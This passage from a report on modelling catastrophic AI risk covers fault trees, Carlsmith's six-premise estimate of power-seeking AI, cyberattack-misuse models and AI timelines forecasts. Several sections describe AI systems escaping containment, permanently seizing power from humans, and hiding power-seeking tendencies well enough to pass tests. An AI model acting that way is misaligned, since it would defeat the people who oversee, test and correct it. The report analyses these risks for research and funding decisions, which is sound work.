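The tree is useful even without numbers. Engineers look for "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that produce the disaster. This tree has two, one that begins with a mistaken release and one that begins with theft. Both also require monitors and responders to fail, so perfect monitoring would block both routes, while perfect security against theft would block only one.

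### Which input deserves research

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, across its plausible range, to see how far the total moves.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Total risk across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releases a dangerous system | 20% | 5–40% | 2.2–6.9% |
| Thieves steal a model | 10% | 5–20% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Monitors miss the problem | 30% | 10–60% | 1.4–8.4% |
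| Responders fail | 50% | 40–60% | 3.4–5.0% |

Monitoring has the largest effect, so studying it would do the most to narrow the estimate of total risk. But as with indicator questions, a narrower estimate may not improve a choice. Suppose a funder must choose between a security project that would halve the chance of theft and a monitoring project that would cut the chance of a miss by a sixth. The security project would lower the total risk from 4.2% to 3.6%, and the monitoring project would lower it to 3.5%, so the funder should choose monitoring.

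If the chance of a miss turns out to be 60%, both projects do twice as much good and monitoring is still better. Research on the input that most affects the total would therefore not help this funder choose. The chance of theft barely affects the total, but security becomes the better project once that chance exceeds 12.5%, which is well within the plausible range. A funder should run the sensitivity analysis on the difference between their options as well as on the total.

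### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than humans in all respects. It then gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

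1. Superintelligence of this kind is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Lower layers add detail. People might create a seed AI through a new design, whole brain emulation or some other route, so an OR gate joins these routes. Emulation needs scanning, translation and simulation, the same three capabilities as in the 2008 roadmap.

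Unlike a plain list of dangers, the tree shows where each intervention might act. Barrett and Baum include five interventions: review boards for risky projects, more safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to police others. They draw a separate arrow to each event that an intervention might affect, because its effect may differ between events. Enhanced humans, for example, might keep up with a slow takeoff but not with a fast one. Safety research connects to 30 events, since the tree has three approaches to safe goals, five ways for each to fail, and two periods (before and during takeoff) in which each failure could occur.

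Barrett and Baum labelled some gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knew which type was correct. One such gate joins four kinds of safety measure that developers might build in before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and anything else. Safety may require only one of these or all four. Suppose each has an independent 40% chance of failing (an invented figure). If one success is enough, the chance of overall failure is 0.4<sup>4</sup>, or 2.6%. If all four must succeed, it is 1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 87%. Changing the 40% to 20% or 60% would affect the result much less than changing the gate.

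Gates are also easy to get wrong. At one point Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but they then restate this as the AI taking off *and* escaping. If each failure has a 50% chance and they are independent, the first version gives a 75% chance that containment fails and the second gives 25%. The second must be right, because an AI that never takes off would lack the capability to escape.

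They assigned no probabilities because they judged many of the inputs too uncertain to quantify without much more research. Their institute, GCRI, takes the same position in *Risk & Decision Analysis*, which favours quantifying risks only where there is a sufficiently rigorous basis. Omitting probabilities avoids false precision, but it leaves a funder with a list of places to intervene and no way to rank them. The tree also leaves out disasters that don't involve a self-improving AI.

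### Mapping the arguments

Other researchers wanted a computer model. Two early efforts, The Uncertain Future and a MATLAB model under way in 2012, don't appear to have led to a published estimate of the risk.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) covers a wider range of questions: which routes might lead to advanced AI, how fast takeoff might be, whether training might produce systems with goals of their own, how much different kinds of safety research could help, and how humans might lose control. It builds on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements among people worried about AI.

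The team wanted to show how one disagreement affects others. Someone who expects advanced AI to act as an agent, for example, has more reason to think it would redesign itself. That makes a very fast takeoff more plausible, which affects the chance of catastrophe. The arrows in the map show that one answer is evidence about another, not necessarily that one event causes another. The map is therefore more directly useful for deciding what to find out than for deciding what to prevent.

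The team planned for experts to supply probabilities that users could replace with their own, and the 2022 report describes software that can accept them. The team was slower to add these numbers than to draw the map. Aryeh Englander, one of the project's leaders, wrote in an online comment, apparently about this project, that the team had not yet done much of the quantitative work or formally surveyed many experts.

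### A chain of six premises

The best-known numerical estimate uses a much simpler structure, a single row of events joined by AND gates. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humans by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain by having power over people.

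Each probability below assumes all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows what the total would be if that row's premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

| Premise | Probability | Running total | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
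| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until almost all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't change the figures for the individual premises. Raising both 40% figures to 57% would account for the increase.

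Those two premises also leave the most room for disagreement. Carlsmith put the third at only 40%, partly because developers might remove much of the danger by training strongly against any power-seeking they can observe. He wasn't sure how often a system would hide its tendencies well enough to pass tests. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control. A disaster on that scale might push governments and companies to fix the problem.

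Readers can substitute their own numbers. Someone who is now certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070, and who keeps the other estimates, gets 7.9%. But the total is very unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith entered low and high estimates for all the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

### Do long chains understate the risk?

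Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple stage fallacy". He thinks people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. The charge has three parts, all of which Carlsmith acknowledges:

- **Conditional probabilities.** *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a statement of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts this problem first. At each stage we have to imagine a world in which all the earlier stages happened, and people don't change their estimates enough.
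- **Reluctance to go high.** If someone is uncomfortable giving any premise more than 80%, each extra premise lowers the answer.
- **Missing routes.** The disaster might happen even if one of the premises is false.

Yudkowsky's example is an article in which the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a LessWrong page on the argument, prediction markets in late March gave Trump, who went on to win the nomination, about a 75% chance. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of being nominated at the convention if he did. The page argues that many people would have called those figures overconfident if they had not had the markets to refer to.

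If an argument has three steps and each is given a probability of 80%, the total is 51%. If we split each step in two and again give every step 80%, the total falls to 26%, although nothing about the world has changed. To be consistent, each half-step would need a probability of about 89%, the square root of 80%. Small errors also compound, so someone who understates the probability of each of six premises by a tenth of its true value ends up with about half the true total.

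The same habits can push an estimate up when the model uses OR gates. Anyone who lists five independent routes to disaster and won't put any of them below 10% will get an overall probability of disaster of at least 41%.

Defenders of the method reply that some events do require many things to happen. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answers that he had wanted it to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He thinks that writing down the steps makes people consider each one and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect things to go more smoothly than they do. Carlsmith adds that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

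He also tested his estimate by regrouping the six premises into three. He gave 65% to the systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 20% to the unsafe ones then causing an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than before. If the objection were right, the shorter chain should have given a higher number. This is weak evidence against the objection, because he chose both sets of numbers, tried to keep them consistent, and was used to thinking in six steps. A better test would give the long version to some people and the short version to others.

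The objection is right about missing routes. Carlsmith calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound for this type of catastrophe, since AI might seize power even if one of his premises were false, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. He also excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to take power for themselves. His 5% is therefore not an estimate of the total existential risk from AI.

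### Models with data: cyberattacks

Newer models of specific harms have something that all of these lacked, which is a record of similar events. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each calculates the expected damage per year:

Damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

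An attack's chance of success depends on a chain of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use. In an invented example, 200 groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Multiplying these gives an expected damage of $40 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the success rate to 5%, and the cost per success by 10%, the expected damage almost doubles, to $79 million.

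Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage with little or no use of AI, using intelligence on current threats, past cases and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change for attackers with access to AI that scored at a given level on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. When a new AI system comes out, anyone can test it and read off the corresponding risk estimate, which is a more direct way to update than any the older models allowed.

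Linking a test score to a crime still requires judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that the relationship is too complex to work out directly, so experts estimate it in a Delphi study, giving a range as well as a best guess. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine risk models. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked for implausible answers. Where human estimates were available for comparison, the language models gave lower estimates of total risk, with less uncertainty.

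In seven of the nine models, the best AI available at the time of the study increased the expected damage. The estimates rose significantly again for an AI that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase, and AI didn't consistently help either amateurs or skilled attackers more. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

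Such a model would be harder to build for biological attacks, because there have been far fewer of them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, include biological weapons and some forms of loss of control in their agenda for AI risk modelling. They note that methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries rely on listing the possible failures in advance, which isn't feasible for general-purpose AI. One adaptation they describe gives bands of risk instead of single probabilities and records the assumptions behind them. They also discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on the others. These make conditional probabilities harder to overlook and can be updated with new evidence from tests or accidents, but experts may struggle to supply all the numbers they need.

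Developers' safety frameworks mostly use a simpler rule. The developer sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, tests whether a model crosses it, and adds safeguards if it does. Murray and colleagues object that this approach doesn't measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on providers of the most advanced models to model risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define them. California's SB 53 and the commitments that 16 developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul also call for risk assessment but leave most of the method open. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues, there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. The cyber models are one candidate, but they aren't an established standard.

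### Disagreement, unknowns and safeguards

Pathway models have so far been better at locating disagreements than at producing a total that anyone should trust. Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praised the power-seeking report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* but thought 5% was "much too low". His own figures fit the three-step version of the argument fairly well:

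- The systems are feasible by 2070: 85%, against Carlsmith's 65%, a factor of 1.3.
- Safe versions are much harder to build: 95% against 35%, a factor of 2.7.
- The unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe: 95% against 20%, a factor of 4.8.

Multiplied together, these give about 77% for Soares and 4.6% for Carlsmith, a factor of 17. Timelines account for very little of the gap. The largest part comes from the final step, where Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings and thinks society may well correct the problem. Soares expects an incompetent response, and thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do great damage and still be stoppable. Comparing the steps, rather than only the totals, suggests that research on how governments and companies respond to serious AI accidents could bring the two estimates closer together.

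A list of premises also lets outsiders contribute. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for its questions. That price may be reasonable if the answers show which premise to study next, but it is high for just another set of overall estimates. Researchers can use the cyber models in a similar way to choose what to test next. The human experts' estimates of AI's effect varied more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities of success, and more at higher levels of AI ability. New tests aimed at the estimates that varied most would probably reduce the uncertainty most.

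People can decide where to place safeguards without agreeing on the total risk. In a simple chain, cutting the probability of any step by a tenth of its value cuts the total risk by a tenth, whether that total is 5% or 77%. The funder can therefore look for the step that is cheapest to reduce by that proportion, and use the tree to check that the same disaster can't happen by another route. A funder choosing between AI and another danger does need the total, and we can't yet tell from the published models whether it is closer to 5% or 77%.

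## Forecasting when AI will advance and how fast

Estimates of when AI will reach given levels of ability, called timelines, accounted for very little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. They matter much more to someone who has already decided to work on AI risk and is choosing what to do first. Takeoff speed matters too, because it limits how long people would have to react once AI began to advance quickly.

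### Choices that depend on dates

Suppose a funder has $1 million for AI safety research (the numbers here are invented). They could hire four experienced researchers for a year, or put two people through four-year doctorates, after which other employers would pay them to do this research. If advanced AI arrives in T years and research after that comes too late, hiring yields 4 years of work and training yields 2 × (T − 4) years. These are equal when T is 6, so a funder deciding at the end of 2026 should hire if advanced AI will arrive before the end of 2032, and train people if it will arrive later.

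To choose between training students and hiring, the funder needs the whole spread of dates when AI might arrive, not just the median. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 3 years or in 15, training yields nothing in the first case and 22 years of work in the second. The average is 11 years of work, almost three times what hiring yields, even though there is an even chance that the students won't finish before AI arrives.

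Takeoff speed affects whether to rely on governments or on a few developers. The EU took just over three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. A government that moves at that pace could wait for clear evidence of danger and still act in time if takeoff lasts five years, but not if it lasts less than about three. If takeoff lasts one year, only laws already in force will help, and a funder who can't get them passed beforehand has to work with the developers.

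Relying on developers is also riskier if takeoff is fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that small gaps in skill between companies could then become large gaps in power. The funder would be depending on whichever company happened to be ahead.

### Extrapolating a measured trend

The best-known trend comes from METR. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR estimates a model's "time horizon":

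1. Time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software.
2. Run the AI model about eight times on each task.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took.
4. Find the task length at which that chance is 50%.

Analysts then plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates and extend the line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. That gives:

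Doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log<sub>2</sub>(new horizon ÷ old horizon) = 12 ÷ log<sub>2</sub>(12) = 3.3 months

Two models are weak evidence of a trend, so METR fits a line through many, but the estimated doubling time still depends on which models and tasks it includes. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports a later estimate of 129 days for models since 2023, with a plausible range of 104 to 158. METR's original long-run estimate was seven months.

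The table extends each trend starting from 12 hours in February 2026. A month of work means 167 hours, and a year of work means 2,000.

| Doubling time | Basis | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Revised tasks, models since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 109 days | Earlier tasks, models since 2024 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 129 days | Later fit, models since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
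| 7 months | Original long-run trend | April 2028 | May 2030 |

All of these dates are for 50% success. According to Metavert, the leading models probably had horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% but only three to four hours at 80%. That gap is at least two doublings, so requiring 80% reliability adds about nine months to the third row.

The straight-line trend is doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A line fitted to the years when models were improving on the shorter tasks may overstate how fast they will progress on longer ones. Long tasks are also harder to score. Metavert reports that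 METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

A bigger worry is that these tasks are tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR has started to test this by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI,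 its staff found none of the tests useful.

### Modelling the inputs

Trends in performance don't show why AI improves, so they give no warning of a change in pace. Some forecasters therefore model the inputs to progress, such as computing power, spending and algorithms. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used biology as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her "anchors" ranged from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations, to all the computation animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, roughly 10<sup>41</sup>. She then projected the price of computing, the most anyone would spend and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when a project could afford each amount. Her median estimate was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040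 two years later.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, maintains a more recent model. It forecasts when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The full model tracks computing, human labour and AI's contribution to its own development. In August 2026 the group also published a simple version that gives similar results.

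The simple version uses "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Call the present uplift *u* and the uplift of an automated coder *v*. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months:

Months to go = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*v* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's three authors, estimates that *u* is 2, *v* is 20 and *d* is 5 months. That gives 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19), or about 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the result of changing one of his estimates at a time.

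| Assumption | Months to go | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The definition of the milestone hardly affects the forecast here, since raising *v* from 20 to 32 delays the date by only four months. Uncertainty about how much AI helps engineers today spreads the date over more than two and a half years. A funder who wanted a better forecast could pay someone to measure that help, and could check the result without waiting for the milestone.

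The full model can also use time horizons or company revenue to set the point at which the automated coder arrives. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs to all three. They mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them.

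Their forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a funder should allow for delays when planning. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, together with superforecasters and members of the public. In the spring of 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Each panellist gave the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this agreement if it happens.

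In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These years are easy to misquote because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' figures together gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. These results are approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

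Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from different definitions. An AI could replace software engineers long before it could outperform the best lawyers, teachers and managers at an affordable price. But the panel also expected slower progress on the same measure. The median expert thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching 80% reliability on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. METR estimated that the best model that spring had reached that reliability on tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings away, which would take under six months if task length doubles every four months and under ten if it doubles every seven.

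Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A funder who consults only one or two specialists will therefore miss much of the variation. Another weakness is that the question is worded in terms of what panellists will agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report after critics found an error in how it had handled a question framed this way.

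### When improvement feeds on itself

None of these methods settles whether AI could start to accelerate its own progress without limit. In 2012 Muehlhauser wanted to fund an economic study of self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky wrote it the following year. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues that the answer depends on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using what it already has to improve itself. The paper looks for clues in human evolution, computer chips and chess programs. It proposes that each side of the dispute write down its assumed returns as a curve, so that some curves could be ruled out by checking them against history. Hardly any data existed at the time on AI that helped to build AI.

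Cunningham and colleagues take up the question with formal models and some data. They track algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Better algorithms affect the pace of further discovery by two routes. They change it directly, for example because the easy ideas have gone. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power, if:

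s + (c × r) > 1

A 1% rise in efficiency directly changes the rate of discovery by *s*% and increases AI's capability by *c*%. A 1% increase in AI's capability speeds up discovery by *r*%. If the sum *s* + *cr* is below 1, each advance brings proportionately less than the one before, and growth slows. If it is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate.

With invented values of 0.4 for *s*, 2 for *c* and 0.2 for *r*, the sum *s* + *cr* is 0.8, and progress fades unless someone keeps adding people or chips. If *r* rises to 0.35, the sum is 1.1 and progress speeds up on its own. Full automation of research therefore does not guarantee an explosion, contrary to what some earlier writers assumed, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

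Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point raised research productivity by 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026, and Anthropic, which makes them, reported that its engineers felt four times as productive. Even if the engineers were right and AI gave them no help at the start of that period, their productivity rose by only about 9% per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4.

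By the same calculation, staff would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR then investigated Anthropic directly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the result, published on 5 November. By October 2026 the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. In informal polls, staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, which METR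 treated as very weak evidence.

If METR is right, this shows that the feedback is no longer negligible, but not that the condition holds. AI could double the pace of research while the sum stays below 1, and the pace would then fall back once staff and computing power stopped growing. Outsiders can't easily check whether METR is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

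Several things could stop an acceleration after it begins. Researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. A similar limit can arise within a single training process. If two steps each use half the computing power and AI can improve only one, even a perfect improvement at most doubles overall efficiency. Progress may also stay confined to tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. That would matter to someone choosing between governments and developers. An AI that was superhuman only at such tasks might leave institutions more time to adapt, though it could still be excellent at hacking.

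### How the forecasts have fared

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its co-authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's own median forecast when they began writing. The dates were never a consensus, but the scenario contains many predictions that anyone can check.

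In February 2026 the group marked its own work. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the numerical predictions at about 65% of the pace in the scenario:

- **Coding test.** They predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** They predicted $18 billion a year for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
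- **Time horizons.** Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of their model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- **Research speed-up.** This was well behind, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start.

The 65% also depends on their choice to give each category equal weight. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75%. In August they revised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%.

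At 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the 21 months from its publication to the start of 2027 become 32. The takeoff it places in 2027 would then begin around the end of that year and finish in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the group put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method's merit is that it uses a track record, but it assumes that a scenario that was roughly right about 2025 is also right about a takeoff that nobody has seen.

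After METR's study of Anthropic, the *AI 2027* prediction that had looked worst in February now looks close. The scenario predicted that AI would speed up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026, and METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as several months ahead of the scenario.

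The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has tended to expect slower progress than occurred. In April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, the old long-run rate. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the institute.

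Respondents to a separate survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the best model got 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. An error in forecasting test scores also doesn't translate directly into an error in forecasting AGI. As Epoch AI points out, two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks that tests are a poor measure of how well AI can do real work.

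### When to pay for another forecast

Forecasts go out of date quickly. The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025, but then Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Waiting for more data may not help much. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily increase if progress is slower than expected.

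Moving a median from 2029 to 2028 would not change the funder's choice between hiring and doctorates, which depends on how much probability lies well beyond 2032. Another survey is unlikely to settle that, since published medians already range from 2028 to the 2050s. The funder also has little need to commission one, because the AI Futures Project aims to update its forecasts every quarter, the institute surveys its panel every month, and both publish the results.

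New measurements are a better use of money. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, and they suggest experiments to measure how much a more capable model raises productivity. Like any study, such measurements are worth funding only if a plausible result could change the funder's choice and would arrive in time.

Otherwise it may be better to look for a plan that does reasonably well no matter when AI arrives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same $1 million could retrain one experienced engineer in six months, after which another employer would pay their salary. The table shows the years of research each option yields.

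| Option | AI in 3 years | AI in 8 years | AI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire four researchers for a year | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fund two doctorates | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Retrain one engineer | 2.5 | 7.5 | 14.5 |

Retraining isn't the best option for any of the three dates, but it always yields at least 60% of what the best one does. If the dates are equally likely and a year of work is worth the same in each case, doctorates yield the most, with an average of 10 years of work against about 8. But research may be worth more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have had time to do any. Retraining has the highest expected value if a year of work is worth between about 3 and 9 times as much in the three-year case as in the others, and hiring does if it is worth more than that.

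The funder choosing between governments and developers could also compromise by supporting a law that passes now but imposes its strictest duties only when a measured trigger occurs, such as independent evidence that AI has tripled the pace of a company's research. The law would cost companies little before the trigger if takeoff is slow, and the three years of legislative work would already be done if it is fast.

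## Comparing AI with other catastrophic risks

Every plan in the last section put the $1 million into AI safety. A foundation that can fund work on any risk also has to consider pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and so does a student who could train in machine learning, virology or arms control.

### Who needs a comparison

Many decisions about catastrophes don't require ranking them. An experienced virologist whose skills would be of little use in AI safety only has to choose between projects on disease. Some measures also help with several dangers at once. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) gives the example of spare capacity in supply chains. Anyone paying for such a measure has less need to know which disaster is most likely.

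Comparing risks is hardest to avoid when an action lowers one and raises another. Baum and Barrett's example is the decision to launch a superintelligent AI, which might prevent other catastrophes if its goals are safe and cause one if they aren't. The people deciding would need to know how large the other risks are without the AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching it carries a 5% risk of catastrophe but would cut all other existential risk from 8% to 2%. Launching would then lower the total risk from 8% to 6.9%. If the other risks were only 4% and the AI would cut them to 1%, launching would raise the total from 4% to about 6%.

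### The size of a risk and the value of the next dollar

Extra money can do more good when spent on a smaller risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one danger has a 10% chance of ending civilisation this century and already attracts $2 billion a year, while another has a 1% chance and attracts $50 million. Suppose also that each doubling of spending on either danger removes a tenth of its remaining risk. Another $50 million a year would double spending on the smaller risk and lower it by 0.1 percentage points. The same money would raise spending on the larger risk by only 2.5% and lower it by about 0.04 points.

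Under this assumption about doubling, we can estimate what the next dollar achieves:

Reduction in risk = 0.15 × risk ÷ current spending

The smaller risk is a tenth of the size but receives a fortieth of the money, so the next dollar does four times as much good there. Additional money does more good there until spending on the smaller risk reaches about $170 million. A rough estimate of that risk is enough for the funder to decide, because at current spending the next dollar does more good there as long as the risk's probability is above 0.25%.

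Real spending has been just as uneven. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The US alone spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, though much of that did little against the worst possible pandemics. If doubling spending would have reduced risk by the same proportion in each field, an extra dollar would have reduced risk more in AI as long as the risk from AI was more than a sixtieth of the risk from pathogens. All the estimates of extinction or existential risk below put it above that threshold. Spending on AI safety has grown since 2020, so a funder today would have to repeat the calculation with current figures.

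### The 2008 volume and Ord's estimates

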